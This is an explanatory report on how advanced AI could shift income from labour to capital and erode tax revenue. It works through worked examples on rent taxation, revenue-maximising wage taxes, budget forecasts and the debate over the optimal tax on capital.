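# Taxing capital, land and the very rich in an economy with advanced AI

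## What governments tax now and how a tax is judged

Capital taxes fall on income from owning things, such as company profits, dividends and gains on shares, or on the things themselves, such as land and large fortunes. In rich countries they raise much less than taxes on wages and consumer spending. Economists have become newly interested in them because advanced AI may shift income from workers to the owners of machines, software and land, which would shrink the part of the economy that now provides most tax revenue. Owners also have more ways than workers to postpone a tax, relabel their income or leave the country, and this is the main reason capital is hard to tax.

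### Where the money comes from

A *tax base* is the thing a tax falls on. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, sorts its members' taxes by base. The table gives each base's share of all tax revenue, national and local, in 2023, the latest year with final figures (OECD, *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*, 2025).

| Tax base | United States | Germany | OECD average |
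|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income | 40.0 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| Social security contributions | 23.5 | 38.4 | 25.5 |
| Company profits | 8.6 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| Goods and services | 16.6 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| Property | 11.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Total tax, % of GDP | 25.6 | 37.3 | 33.7 |

The United States is the only OECD member without a value added tax, a tax on consumer spending that firms pay in stages along the supply chain, so it relies more on income taxes. The property tax category includes yearly taxes on land and buildings as well as inheritance and wealth taxes. Taxes on large fortunes are therefore only part of a category that raises a small share of revenue in most countries.

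Individual income tax falls on pensions, self-employment and investment income as well as wages. The OECD (2025) asked governments to split their income tax receipts by source, and 29 did so, though Japan could isolate only wages. On average they raised 8.6% of GDP from the tax. Employment supplied 6.0 points of that, pensions and benefits 1.2, self-employment 0.9 and capital income 0.5. Capital income yielded the most in Norway, where it raised only 1.3% of GDP. If about seven-tenths of income tax comes from employment, social contributions and income tax on wages together supply roughly 42% of all tax revenue in the average OECD country. This estimate is rough because the 29 countries are not the whole membership, and it leaves out the separate payroll taxes that some governments charge.

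Governments have not become less dependent on taxing labour. Tax revenue in OECD countries reached a record average of 34.1% of GDP in 2024, and the OECD (2025) attributed the rise largely to taxes on labour. Income tax revenue grew as a share of GDP in 28 of 36 countries as governments raised effective tax rates on work to meet spending pressures.

The US federal government depends even more on taxing wages. In fiscal 2025 it collected $5.2 trillion, of which 51% came from individual income tax, 33% from payroll taxes, 9% from corporate income tax and 4% from customs duties, according to the *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the agency that prepares budget estimates for Congress. Wages are the largest part of the income tax base, but the base also includes business profits, because most American businesses are not corporations and their owners pay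 tax on the profits through their own returns, according to the Tax Policy Center's *America At 250*. A better gauge of the dependence on wages is the tax that employers and other payers withhold before the money reaches the taxpayer. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) puts withheld taxes at $2.2 trillion from October 2025 to April 2026, two-thirds of the $3.3 trillion in total receipts.

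### High earners, the very wealthy and the rate they pay

Income is measured over a year and wealth at a single moment, so the people with the highest incomes are often not the people with the largest fortunes. Suppose a surgeon earns a salary of $900,000 and pays $315,000 in tax, while a company founder draws a salary of $200,000, pays $60,000 in tax, and owns shares worth $5 billion, which rise by 8% during the year. The founder's $400 million gain is *unrealised*, meaning she has not sold the shares, and most income taxes ignore such gains until a sale. Raising the top rate of income tax would therefore add a good deal to the surgeon's tax bill and almost nothing to the founder's.

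The *statutory rate* is the rate written in the law. An *effective rate* is the tax actually paid divided by a stated measure of income or wealth, so it depends on which measure is used. The surgeon's effective rate is 35%. The founder's is 30% of her taxable income, 0.015% of her income with the unrealised gain included, and about 0.001% of her wealth. All three of the founder's rates are correct, and much of the dispute over how little billionaires pay is about which one to use. These effective rates are averages, whereas the *marginal rate* is the tax on the next dollar, which is the rate that matters to someone deciding whether to earn that dollar.

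Throughout the tax system, what people and companies pay differs from the rates set in law. The OECD cites research by its economist Diana Hourani finding that people with some capital income generally faced lower effective rates than people who lived on wages alone. For companies, Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* puts Google's worldwide effective rate at about 15.6%, against a US federal statutory rate of 21%. The usual measure of tax on labour is the tax wedge, which is income tax plus the worker's and employer's social contributions, minus cash benefits, as a share of the full cost of employing the person. It averaged 35.1% for a single worker in 2025, according to the trade site Regfollower's report on the OECD's annual study of wage taxes.

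### Normal return and rent

An investor has $100 and can earn 5% on it elsewhere, untaxed and at the same risk. She will put it into any project that leaves her at least 5% after tax. One project pays 12%. The first five percentage points are the *normal return*, the risk-adjusted return just high enough to make the investment happen. The remaining seven are *rent*, income above what was needed for her to invest. Much of the argument in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) depends on this distinction, because a government can tax rent without stopping the activity that earns it.

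If an investor requires a 5% return and has a project that earns 12%, the remaining 7% is rent. A tax of half the rent leaves her 8.5%, and a tax of 90% of it leaves her 5.7%, so she goes ahead in both cases. A tax of half the whole return leaves her 6%, so she still goes ahead, but she would turn down a project that earns 8% before tax because she would keep only 4%. In general, a tax at rate τ on the whole return stops every project that earns between 5% and 5%/(1 − τ), which at a 50% rate means between 5% and 10%. A tax on rent alone leaves her 5% + (1 − τ)(r − 5%) on a project that earns r, which is above 5% whenever r is.

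Taxing the normal return also penalizes saving, and the penalty compounds. A dollar that grows at 5% for 30 years becomes $4.32. With a 40% tax on the yearly return, it grows at 3% and becomes $2.43. The saver has 44% less to spend in old age, while someone who spends the dollar today loses nothing. This is the main reason textbooks advise against taxing normal returns. Korinek and Lockwood note that the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez disagree and recommend taxing capital income without exempting the normal return.

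A tax office cannot observe the lowest return an investor would have accepted, but a *cash-flow tax* does not require it to. The investor deducts the whole $100 in the year she spends it, gets no deduction for interest, and pays tax on everything that comes back. At a 50% rate, the deduction saves her $50 now, and a year later she pays $56 on her $112. In effect, the government has put up half the money and received half the proceeds. Its $50 would have grown to $52.50 at 5%, so it is $3.50 ahead, which is half of the $7 of rent. On a project that returns only 5%, the government gains nothing beyond that 5%, and the tax does not discourage the investment.

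Risk makes rents hard to tax. Suppose, in another invented example, that an investor puts $100 into each of ten ventures. Nine fail completely and one returns $1,050, so she earns a normal 5% overall and no rent. If the government looks only at the winner, which gained 950%, and takes half of everything above a 5% return, it collects $472.50 and leaves her with $577.50 of her original $1,000. She would not have invested on those terms. If the government also refunded half of the shortfall below a 5% return on the nine failures, the refunds would total $472.50 and her net tax would be zero, as it should be when there is no rent. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a rent tax needs to treat gains and losses symmetrically, which is difficult in practice, and that a high return after the fact may only be compensation for bearing risk.

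Some rents are easier to identify. Nobody had to be paid to create a building plot, so the income from the bare site is rent. Radio spectrum is similar, and some unique datasets may be too. Korinek and Lockwood caution that taxes on such fixed factors can raise only limited revenue in today's economy.

### Who bears a tax and how the base responds

The person who sends the money to the tax office may not be the one who ends up poorer. Economists call the final distribution of the burden the *incidence* of the tax, and it depends on how readily each side of a market can walk away. Let e_S be the percentage by which sellers change the quantity they offer when the price moves by 1%, and e_D the same for buyers, both as positive numbers. For a small tax in a competitive market:

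sellers' share of the burden = e_D / (e_S + e_D)

In the labour market, workers are the sellers. With illustrative elasticities of 0.25 for workers and 0.75 for employers, workers bear 75% of a payroll tax through lower take-home pay, whichever side the law charges. Eight of the 38 OECD countries raise more in social contributions from employees than from employers, but this split doesn't show who bears the burden. The supply of land is fixed, so e_S is zero and the formula puts the whole tax on the landowner. It is harder to tell who bears corporate tax. A company is a legal form, so some mixture of shareholders, workers and customers must bear its taxes, and the mixture depends largely on whether investment can go abroad.

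Forecasters also need to know the *elasticity* of the tax base, which is the percentage by which the base changes when the share the taxpayer keeps changes by 1%. If a government raises a rate from 40% to 46%, the taxpayer's share falls from 60 cents in the dollar to 54, a drop of 10%. With an elasticity of 0.25, a base of $100 billion shrinks by 2.5% to $97.5 billion, and revenue rises from $40 billion to $44.85 billion. Without any response, revenue would have been $46 billion, so the response removes about a fifth of the expected gain. Some studies instead report a *semi-elasticity*, the percentage change in the base for each percentage point on the rate, which is about 0.42 here, and confusing the two can cause large forecasting errors.

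An elasticity also combines very different responses, such as working less, hiding income, moving away and changing when income is received. For example, Dutch owners of closely held companies paid themselves profits early, in 2023, because a tax reform was due in 2024. The self-employed share of Dutch income tax jumped from 21.9% to 28.9% that year, according to the OECD. An estimate of the lasting response based on comparing 2023 with 2024 would be far too high.

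### Where a tax applies

When an owner lives in one country, produces in a second and sells in a third, any of the three could claim the tax. A *residence* tax follows the owner or the company's legal home, a *source* tax applies where production happens, and a *destination* tax applies where the customers are. People can change residence, and companies can shift factories or just the profits on their books, but a firm can escape a destination tax only by giving up its customers. However, a destination tax on sales works much like a consumption tax, and buyers may bear a good part of it.

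Countries have traditionally taxed companies based on where they have their headquarters and physical presence. The Windfall Trust explains that under those rules a company could earn billions from advertising in France and owe no corporate tax there if it had no significant presence in the country. It says Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, where it earns less than half of its revenue. An international plan called Pillar One would shift part of the tax base to the countries where customers live. Those countries could tax a quarter of a company's residual profit, defined as profit above 10% of sales. For example, a firm with $100 billion of sales and $30 billion of profit would have $20 billion of residual profit. Customers' countries could tax $5 billion of that, and a country with a tenth of the sales could tax $500 million. The plan has stalled, mainly over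 American objections.

### Fiscal capacity and transformative AI

*Fiscal capacity* is the revenue a government can raise and keep raising, both as a share of output and in absolute terms. Tax came to 31% of GDP in high-income countries in 2023, 19% in middle-income countries and 13% in low-income ones, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. Poorer countries also take over half of their revenue from goods and services, so a fall in wages would affect their budgets more through lower consumer spending than through lower taxes on wages.

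Tax revenue can rise even as it falls as a share of GDP. The share fell in thirteen OECD countries in 2024, but in ten of them revenue still rose, though more slowly than output. If AI makes an economy much larger, a government could collect a smaller share and still have more to spend, though the pensions and public wages it has to pay might grow as well.

A tax's ability to keep raising revenue matters as much as how much it raises at first. US customs revenue rose from $77 billion in fiscal 2024 to $195 billion in 2025 because of new tariffs. Then the Supreme Court struck down a large portion of them, the Treasury paid $145 billion in refunds, and net customs revenue for fiscal 2026 fell to about $173 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). That year, the federal government took in $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion,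 with debt service equivalent to a quarter of receipts. Any loss of tax revenue from wages would further strain this budget.

*Transformative AI* means machines able to do virtually all economically valuable work. Korinek and Lockwood's use of the term covers both robots that do physical jobs and software that does office jobs. This is a high threshold, and AI could affect a tax system long before reaching it.

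### The questions for a designer

Someone who has to design a tax for such an economy, or judge a proposal for one, faces these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How much revenue would the present system lose if labour's share of income fell, and how much would growth give back?
2. Which bases should make up the difference: consumption, normal returns, rents or wealth?
3. What rate on the highest earners brings in the most money?
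4. How can a government tax fortunes that grow without ever appearing as income?
5. How many wealthy people would leave, and how much revenue would go with them? Two forecasts of California's 2026 billionaire tax give a worked case.
6. How much profit and investment would companies move abroad?
7. How can assessors value land apart from its buildings, and how much could a tax on it raise, now and with advanced AI?
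8. Should governments tax AI services, computing power or AI profits, or own shares in the companies?
9. What gets a tax on the rich through a legislature, and what keeps it in force afterwards?

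## Forecasting what advanced AI does to tax revenue

### Revenue as a share of output

All the income an economy produces goes either to workers or to owners of capital, so a government's revenue depends on how heavily it taxes each kind of income and how large each kind is. Call the owners' fraction α, the *capital share*. The workers' fraction, the *labour share*, is then 1 − α. If τ_L and τ_K are the effective tax rates on the two kinds of income:

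revenue as a share of output = τ_L × (1 − α) + τ_K × α

Suppose a government takes 30% of labour income and 20% of capital income, and capital's share of output is 35%. It collects 0.30 × 65% + 0.20 × 35%, or 26.5% of output. If AI pushes the capital share up to 70%, it collects 0.30 × 30% + 0.20 × 70%, or 23%. Revenue falls by 0.1% of output for each percentage point of income that moves from labour to capital because the tax rate on capital is ten points lower; if the rates were equal, revenue would stay at the same share of output.

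Growth can offset the revenue lost when income shifts from labor to capital. If output doubles from 100 to 200 while the capital share rises to 70%, revenue rises from 26.5 to 46, or about 74%. Output has to grow by only about 15% (26.5/23 − 1) to keep revenue at 26.5. At 2% growth a year, that takes about seven years, so a slow shift in income shares rarely reduces revenue in absolute terms.

Breaking even on revenue is not enough, though, if the government also has to support people who have lost wages. When output reaches 115 in this example, the government has only as much money as before, while workers' after-tax pay has fallen from 45.5 to about 24. To maintain its old services and also restore that pay, the government needs output to grow by about 64% from its original level. This assumes that the old services cost no more in a richer economy. If their cost rises in line with output,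 the government needs 26.5% of output to fund them but collects only 23%, so growth cannot close the gap.

The two tax rates can also change without any new law. Income tax is progressive, so one lawyer who earns $300,000 and is taxed at 30% pays $90,000, while ten cleaners who each earn $30,000 and are taxed at 15% pay $45,000 in total. AI that replaces lawyers therefore lowers the average rate on labour, and AI that raises the pay of top earners increases it. The formula has no separate term for consumption taxes, so a forecaster has to include them in the rates on the income that pays for the spending.

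### The most that taxes on work can raise

A government could answer a falling labour share by taxing wages more heavily. Korinek and Lockwood work out how far that can go. In their model people work less as the tax rises, and the amount of labour is proportional to (1 − τ_L)^ε, where ε is the elasticity of labour supply. Output depends on labour raised to the power 1 − α, so total pay shrinks in proportion to (1 − τ_L)^(ε(1 − α)). Revenue is the tax rate times that shrinking base, and it peaks at these values:

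revenue-maximising rate on wages = 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α))

maximum labour-tax revenue as a share of output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the formulas give:

| Capital share | Revenue-maximising rate on wages | Maximum labour-tax revenue, % of output |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 75% | 49% |
| 60% | 83% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |

The peak tax rate on wages rises with the capital share because discouraging work does less damage when work contributes less to output. But the tax base shrinks. At a capital share of 90%, a government that took almost all wages would raise less than 10% of output.

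These figures are upper limits rather than targets. At a capital share of 35%, a 75% tax on wages would leave output about 37% lower than with no wage tax, so the revenue, 49% of output, would come from a much smaller economy.

The result also assumes Cobb-Douglas production, in which each factor's share of income stays the same however much of it firms use. Other assumptions are that everyone faces one flat tax rate, that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, and that the capital stock and the consumption tax don't change. The fixed capital stock matters most, because investors build fewer factories when there are fewer workers to staff them. If capital shrank in proportion to labour, the ceiling would be (1 − α)/(1 + ε), which gives 43%, 27% and 6.7% for the three rows. Once taxes on wages can't raise enough revenue, the government needs another tax base, such as consumption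 or rents.

### Whether labour's share will fall

The formula takes the capital share as given, so it can't be used to forecast whether AI will raise that share. Labour's share could hold steady or even rise if customers still want some work that machines can't do. Suppose an economy sells only software, which machines make, and personal care, which people provide, and customers always buy one unit of each together. When both cost $1, care accounts for half of all spending. If AI cuts the price of software to 10 cents and care still costs $1, care accounts for $1 of every $1.10 spent, and labour's share rises from 50% to 91%. Labour's share would instead fall if customers were happy to replace care with cheap software, or if machines learned to provide the care.

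Economists disagree about how far AI will shift income from labour to capital. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites some work in which the capital share settles well below 100% even with nearly complete automation, and other work in which it climbs much higher. It also cites evidence that American output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, through one new technology after another. Korinek and Lockwood accept that labour's share may not fall, since people may still want some things made by humans, and that wages could rise in absolute terms even as they shrink as a share of income.

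The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, goes further and argues that the tax base is safe. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calculates how far labour's share would have to fall before US tax revenue did. Starting from a share of 57% and revenue of about $4.7 trillion, the share would have to drop to about 52% for revenue to fall the next year, and to about 21% for revenue to be below its starting level ten years later. Labour's share has mostly stayed between 57% and 64% since the 1950s.

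The calculation overstates the loss in one respect, because ITIF counts no tax on the income that moves to capital. But it also assumes that the economy grows by more than 4% a year including inflation, so it tests only whether revenue falls in nominal dollars. With growth of 2% after inflation, the same method puts the ten-year threshold at about 39% instead of 21%. That would still be a huge fall by historical standards. Whether those standards apply is disputed, however, because workers displaced by earlier machines could move to tasks that no machine did well, and transformative AI by definition leaves few such tasks.

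### What the forecasters expect

Official forecasts assume that AI will have a small effect. CBO's projections include an extra 0.1 percentage points a year of growth in *total factor productivity* (output growth that additional workers and equipment don't explain) over the coming decade, according to Dynan and colleagues. That makes output 1% higher in 2036 than it would be without AI, according to Fortune (2026). *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (2026), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports estimates ranging from a total gain of less than 1% over a decade to a gain of more than one percentage point every year.

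The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre that models federal policy, estimates that in its rapid-growth scenario federal revenue in 2030 would be up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, above CBO's baseline, according to excerpts in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). John Iselin and Ryan Nunn, who ran the model, estimate that the gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. The shift towards capital therefore roughly halves the revenue gain from growth. In the rapid-growth scenario the economy grows by 3.3% a year, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), and CBO's projected deficit for 2030 is $2.2 trillion, about ten times the extra revenue. In the lab's slow-growth scenario revenue hardly changes.

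The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37%. Corporate profit is taxed at 21%, and a top-rate shareholder who sells shares or receives a dividend then pays 23.8% on what is left, for a combined rate of 39.8%. Capital is still taxed lightly in practice because, as Axios notes, pension accounts and charitable endowments own much of it and enjoy tax protection, and other owners can put off selling.

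Dynan and colleagues estimate the actual tax rate on capital income from AI. For new investments that earn only the normal return, they use 10%, a rough average of CBO's figures of about 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings. For rents and profits from existing assets, they use 28%, which combines the 21% corporate rate with a tax of about 9% on shareholders' gains. The 9% allows for delay and for gains that escape tax at death. They assume that half of AI income falls into each category, which gives 19%, and cut that to 15% for evasion. The average federal tax rate on the richest fifth of households is 25.9%, so income that goes to capital yields 42% less federal tax than the same income spread over that group's wages and investments.

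They apply these rates to four scenarios, each of which adds to the AI growth already in CBO's forecast. The fifth scenario in the table is their variant of the fourth, with the gains split between wages and capital.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's forecast | none | none | | 175 |
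| Shared gains | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion | 136 |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | none | richest fifth | 126 |
| Job losses, some new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | richest fifth | 126 |
| Capital takes the gains | 1 point | 6% | capital owners in richest fifth | 126 |
| Same growth, gains split | 1 point | 6% | richest fifth, wages and capital | 81 |

Debt is now about 101% of GDP, so it rises in every scenario except the last. Debt of 126% of GDP would be higher than the peak after the Second World War, as the Tax Policy Center points out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. Unequal gains help the budget because rich households pay higher tax rates. But doubling the growth rate does not reduce the debt any further if all the new income goes to capital.

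A rough calculation with the revenue formula gives a similar result. In the scenario where the gains go to capital, GDP ends up 35% higher than it would have been. If the original income is taxed at the 20.6% average federal rate and the additional income at 15%, revenue rises by about a quarter but falls from 20.6% to 19.1% of GDP.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, are more worried, partly because of which workers they expect AI to replace. In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) writes that AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts and software developers among the hardest hit. These workers pay a large share of income tax, so each lost job reduces revenue by a large amount. In most of their scenarios, Dynan and colleagues instead assume that the highest earners gain. Much of the difference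 between the two outlooks comes from these assumptions, and neither team claims to know which is right.

Tax revenue also depends on the price of AI. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) compares a world where a few firms charge monopoly prices for AI with one where anyone can buy it at cost. Suppose an employee did $100 of work and paid $30 in tax on it. If a monopolist sells the same work for $100 and spends $10 running the system, the government gets 21% of the $90 profit, or $18.90. If competition drives the price down to $10, there is no profit to tax. Customers keep the $90, and the US federal government collects little when they spend it because it has no general tax on consumption.

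Prices across the economy might then fall, which would reduce tax receipts in dollars while the dollar value of the national debt stayed the same. Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour, even in the monopoly case. They also find that even if displaced workers moved to jobs with similar pay, the interruption alone would hurt the budget about as much as a recession.

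Outside the United States the outlook may be worse, because many countries would buy AI from foreign companies whose profits they can't tax. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, written for Windfall Trust by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates an average OECD country under six scenarios. Over ten years, total tax revenue is roughly flat in the best case and 15% lower in the worst. With modest support for displaced workers, the worst case is a 28% decline. The Yale and Windfall Trust results are compatible because a country that hosts AI companies taxes some of their profits, while one that only uses their products loses tax on wages and gets whatever growth the products bring.

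### Spending that rises with AI

In the "shared gains" scenario, faster growth reduces debt by 39% of GDP over 30 years. Dynan and colleagues attribute only 2 points of this to higher revenue as a share of GDP, 7 to the combined effect of growth and interest rates on existing debt, and 30 to spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security, the US public pension, raises payments to people already retired in line with prices, not wages. CBO also assumes that much other spending responds little or not at all to faster growth. In the researchers' own version, which is less strict than CBO's, spending that Congress sets each year falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

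They doubt that voters would accept this. US spending outside the largest benefit programmes has grown roughly in line with GDP for decades, and so has revenue. If Congress kept all non-interest spending in line with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain. Many public services also cost more as the economy grows because governments have to compete for nurses and teachers with employers who pay rising wages. If AI pushed wages down, that pressure would ease, but the cost of supporting people without work would rise. Those people might also have less political leverage to win support.

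Higher interest rates could also offset some of the gain. CBO expects rates to rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does, because faster growth makes investment more attractive and firms compete to borrow. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if rates didn't rise at all, debt in the shared-gains scenario would be lower by a further 12% of GDP. An inflow of foreign money might hold rates down, or a rush to build data centres and power plants might push them up.

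*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026) is a Brookings working paper by economists there and at the Federal Reserve. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that the paper estimates AI could reduce the deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption AI causes could cancel more than half of the saving.

Ageing will strain budgets whatever AI does. The IMF expects the number of older people for every 100 workers in OECD countries to rise from 33 in 2025 to 52 by 2050, which would add about 3% of GDP to pension and health spending. An OECD working paper, *The impact of population ageing on tax revenues in OECD countries*, estimates that ageing will also reduce tax revenue by an average of one percentage point of GDP by 2060, and by more than two points in over ten countries, according to Regfollower. Ageing would therefore leave the average country with a gap of around 4%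 of GDP, slightly more than the 3.5 points lost to the shift to capital in the illustrative example, and a country could face both at once.

### What jobs and receipts show so far

AI had left little trace in American productivity statistics by early 2026. Output per hour has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, compared with 1.3% from 2013 to 2019, and optimists credit AI. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, instead attributes the faster growth to companies letting go of workers they had kept during the pandemic but didn't need, according to a Chinese-language summary, Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026).

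Total factor productivity, corrected for how intensively firms used their workers and machines, rose by 0.07% in the four quarters to March 2026. Six measures of AI adoption in each industry did not explain the differences in productivity growth between industries. The data end in March, so they miss any effects of newer systems since then.

Small errors in forecasting productivity growth matter for the budget. According to the same summary, a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. CBO's forecast includes a boost of that size from AI, so if AI contributed nothing, deficits would be roughly $300 billion larger. CBO expects deficits to total $24.4 trillion from 2027 to 2036, according to its *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*.

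According to an opinion piece in Reason (2026), the mass layoffs that some economists feared in AI-heavy industries had not happened by June 2026, but openings for young workers in some fields had begun to shrink. Reduced hiring affects tax revenue more slowly than layoffs do. A layoff removes a whole salary from the tax base immediately. When a company doesn't hire a trainee, the tax base loses a small salary now and a much larger one ten or fifteen years later, when the trainee would have been a senior employee, so payroll receipts could look healthy for years.

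Labour's share of income shows no clear effect from AI either. ITIF put it at 57% in 2023, the bottom of its range since the 1950s, but it had fallen by an average of only about 0.1% a year, and most of that decline came before modern AI existed.

According to the IMF, the sharp rise in US federal revenue in 2025 came from the new tariffs, so AI did not cause it.

Capital gains from the AI boom are harder to track. Shareholders owe tax only when they sell. If AI companies' shares gained $1 trillion and taxable owners sold enough to realise a tenth of that gain in a year, the Treasury would receive at most $23.8 billion. The tax usually arrives with quarterly estimated payments and annual returns, mixed with tax on business income, and detailed statistics on its source come much later. A forecaster who sees unusually large payments in April can guess that share sales caused them but can't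 immediately confirm it.

Faster write-offs for equipment currently hold down corporate tax receipts. A company that spends $10 billion on servers that last five years would ordinarily deduct $2 billion a year from its profit, which saves $420 million in tax each year at a 21% rate. If it can deduct everything at once, it saves $2.1 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards. The total saving is the same, but getting it earlier is worth about $190 million to the company at 5% interest. The reduction in annual tax receipts is much larger than that while investment is growing, because the tax deferred on each year's new purchases exceeds the extra tax collected on earlier ones.

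Weak corporate receipts during a data-centre boom are therefore partly due to timing, but part of the loss is permanent, judging by CBO's 6% effective rate on equipment. The corporate provisions of the 2025 tax law, including the return of full write-offs, cut CBO's projection of corporate tax revenue by $352 billion, out of a total revenue reduction of $4.9 trillion, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute.

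Local governments have already raised money from the data-centre boom through existing property taxes. Loudoun County in Virginia reduced the tax burden on its residents in 2025 partly because of property tax from its data centres, according to a Tax Foundation commentary in Fortune (2026). Few places have so many data centres, so the example doesn't show what an average county could raise.

A fall in the value of AI companies would hurt budgets before any large loss of jobs did. The IMF modelled a scenario in which investors lose confidence in AI and US share prices fall 20%, about half as much as they fell after the dot-com bubble. This raised its bad-case forecast for global public debt three years ahead by 2.4% of world GDP. Debt has only a 5% chance of exceeding that forecast.

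## Choosing what to tax when income shifts from work to capital

A government that can no longer rely on wage taxes has to consider taxing consumption, capital income and wealth. The case for taxing economic rents is straightforward because such a tax does not discourage investment. Economists disagree mainly about whether to tax the normal return to capital, and this disagreement matters more as capital's share of income grows.

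### Why standard theory spares the normal return

A tax on the return to saving works like a sales tax whose rate rises the longer the buyer waits. In the earlier example, a 40% tax on a 5% return cost someone who saved for 30 years as much as a 78% sales tax would have. The equivalent sales tax rate is 21% after ten years and 162% after fifty.

Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 when it is wasteful to tax some goods more heavily than others. Their theorem applies when the amount of free time people have does not change how they divide their money among goods. People with the same pay then buy the same things, so a tax on yachts reaches the rich only because they earn more. A progressive tax on earnings reaches them for the same reason without distorting what they buy. Spending later in life counts as another good, so the theorem also rules out a tax on the normal return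 to saving. Korinek and Lockwood note that most economists think the assumption about free time is reasonable for most goods but fails for some.

Kenneth Judd (1985) and Christophe Chamley (1986) reached a similar answer for an economy in which people live forever. Both assumed that the government uses flat-rate taxes and that a ceiling on the capital tax prevents confiscation. Chamley treated everyone as identical, while Judd separated capitalists, who live on their returns, from workers, who spend everything they earn. In both models the best tax on capital is zero once the economy settles into a steady state, even if the government in Judd's model cares only about workers. A common explanation is that a permanent tax on capital leaves workers with fewer machines and therefore lower wages, but economists have never agreed on one.

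### The dispute over the zero rate

Straub and Werning (2020) argue in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* that a zero long-run tax on capital does not follow even from Chamley's and Judd's own models. The best long-run rate depends on the *intertemporal elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when the return to saving changes. If it is below one, capitalists who learn of a heavy tax in the distant future save more now to make up for the loss. Their extra saving buys machines, which raises wages and tax revenue for a long time before the high rate arrives. A government that wants to help workers therefore does best with a capital tax that keeps rising.

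In Judd's model, the capital tax settles at a high level, and the rate on wealth approaches 100% if the government has no spending of its own to finance. If the elasticity is above one, the tax instead falls to zero, but a yearly wealth tax could take centuries to drop below 1%. In Chamley's model, the tax can stay at its ceiling forever if the elasticity is below one and the government starts with enough debt.

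Chari, Nicolini and Teles (2018), in *Optimal Capital Taxation Revisited*, defend the zero rate. They let the government tax consumption and dividends as well as wages and capital, and they require it to keep the promises it made a period earlier about the value of people's wealth. With the preferences that macroeconomists usually assume, they find that the government should never discourage investment. They attribute the positive rates in other work to the government wanting to seize the wealth that exists at the start and lacking other tools. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High* (2020), argues that both the zero and the very high rates result from an oddity in the mathematics of infinity that has little bearing on real tax policy.

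In a 2011 article, Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez argued that a theoretical result should guide policy only if it rests on mechanisms that matter in practice, holds when its assumptions change and leads to a tax that governments can administer. They judged that the zero-rate results fail this test.

*AI, Automation and Taxation*, a survey by Bastani and Waldenström (2024), gives practical reasons for taxing capital income. If salaries are taxed at 45% and dividends at 25%, a business owner who relabels $100,000 of her pay as dividends saves $20,000, so taxing capital income also protects revenue from taxes on work. High earners may also save so they can work less later and pay tax at lower rates, and a tax on savings discourages this. Finally, two people with the same salary may earn very different returns on their savings, and a tax on wages doesn't capture the difference.

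That last point matters for AI because large investors may gain more from AI than small ones. The survey describes simulations by Gerritsen and colleagues in which most people should pay a higher rate on capital income than on wages if bigger savings earn higher returns. The result does not hold if high returns instead go to people with high earning ability.

### What a consumption tax falls on

A consumption tax avoids penalising patience, and Korinek and Lockwood make it the main tax for an economy in which machines do most of the work and people still do the consuming. They show that a constant consumption tax at rate τ, added to shop prices, has the same effect as a wage tax plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at the rate

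τ / (1 + τ)

For a 50% consumption tax, the formula gives one-third. A worker who earns $60,000 and spends all of it gets $40,000 of goods and pays $20,000 in tax, just as she would with a 33% wage tax. Someone who already owns $3 million can buy $2 million of goods. If she waits until her money has doubled to $6 million, she can buy $4 million, which is again a third less than without the tax, so the tax gives her no reason to spend early. The government collects a consumption tax later than a wage tax, and the two match exactly only if it saves the wage tax revenue in the meantime.

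Because a consumption tax falls on wealth that already exists, it can redistribute from owners without discouraging new saving. It is contentious for the same reason, since a retiree who paid income tax throughout her career would pay again when she spent her savings. Korinek and Lockwood do not recommend an explicit one-time wealth levy because people may see it as expropriation and may not believe that it will happen only once. They acknowledge that an unexpected rise in the consumption tax amounts to such a levy.

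By one rough estimate, a 37.5% consumption tax, equivalent to a 27% tax on wages and existing wealth, could replace all current US taxes. The estimate assumes people would keep consuming two-thirds of national income.

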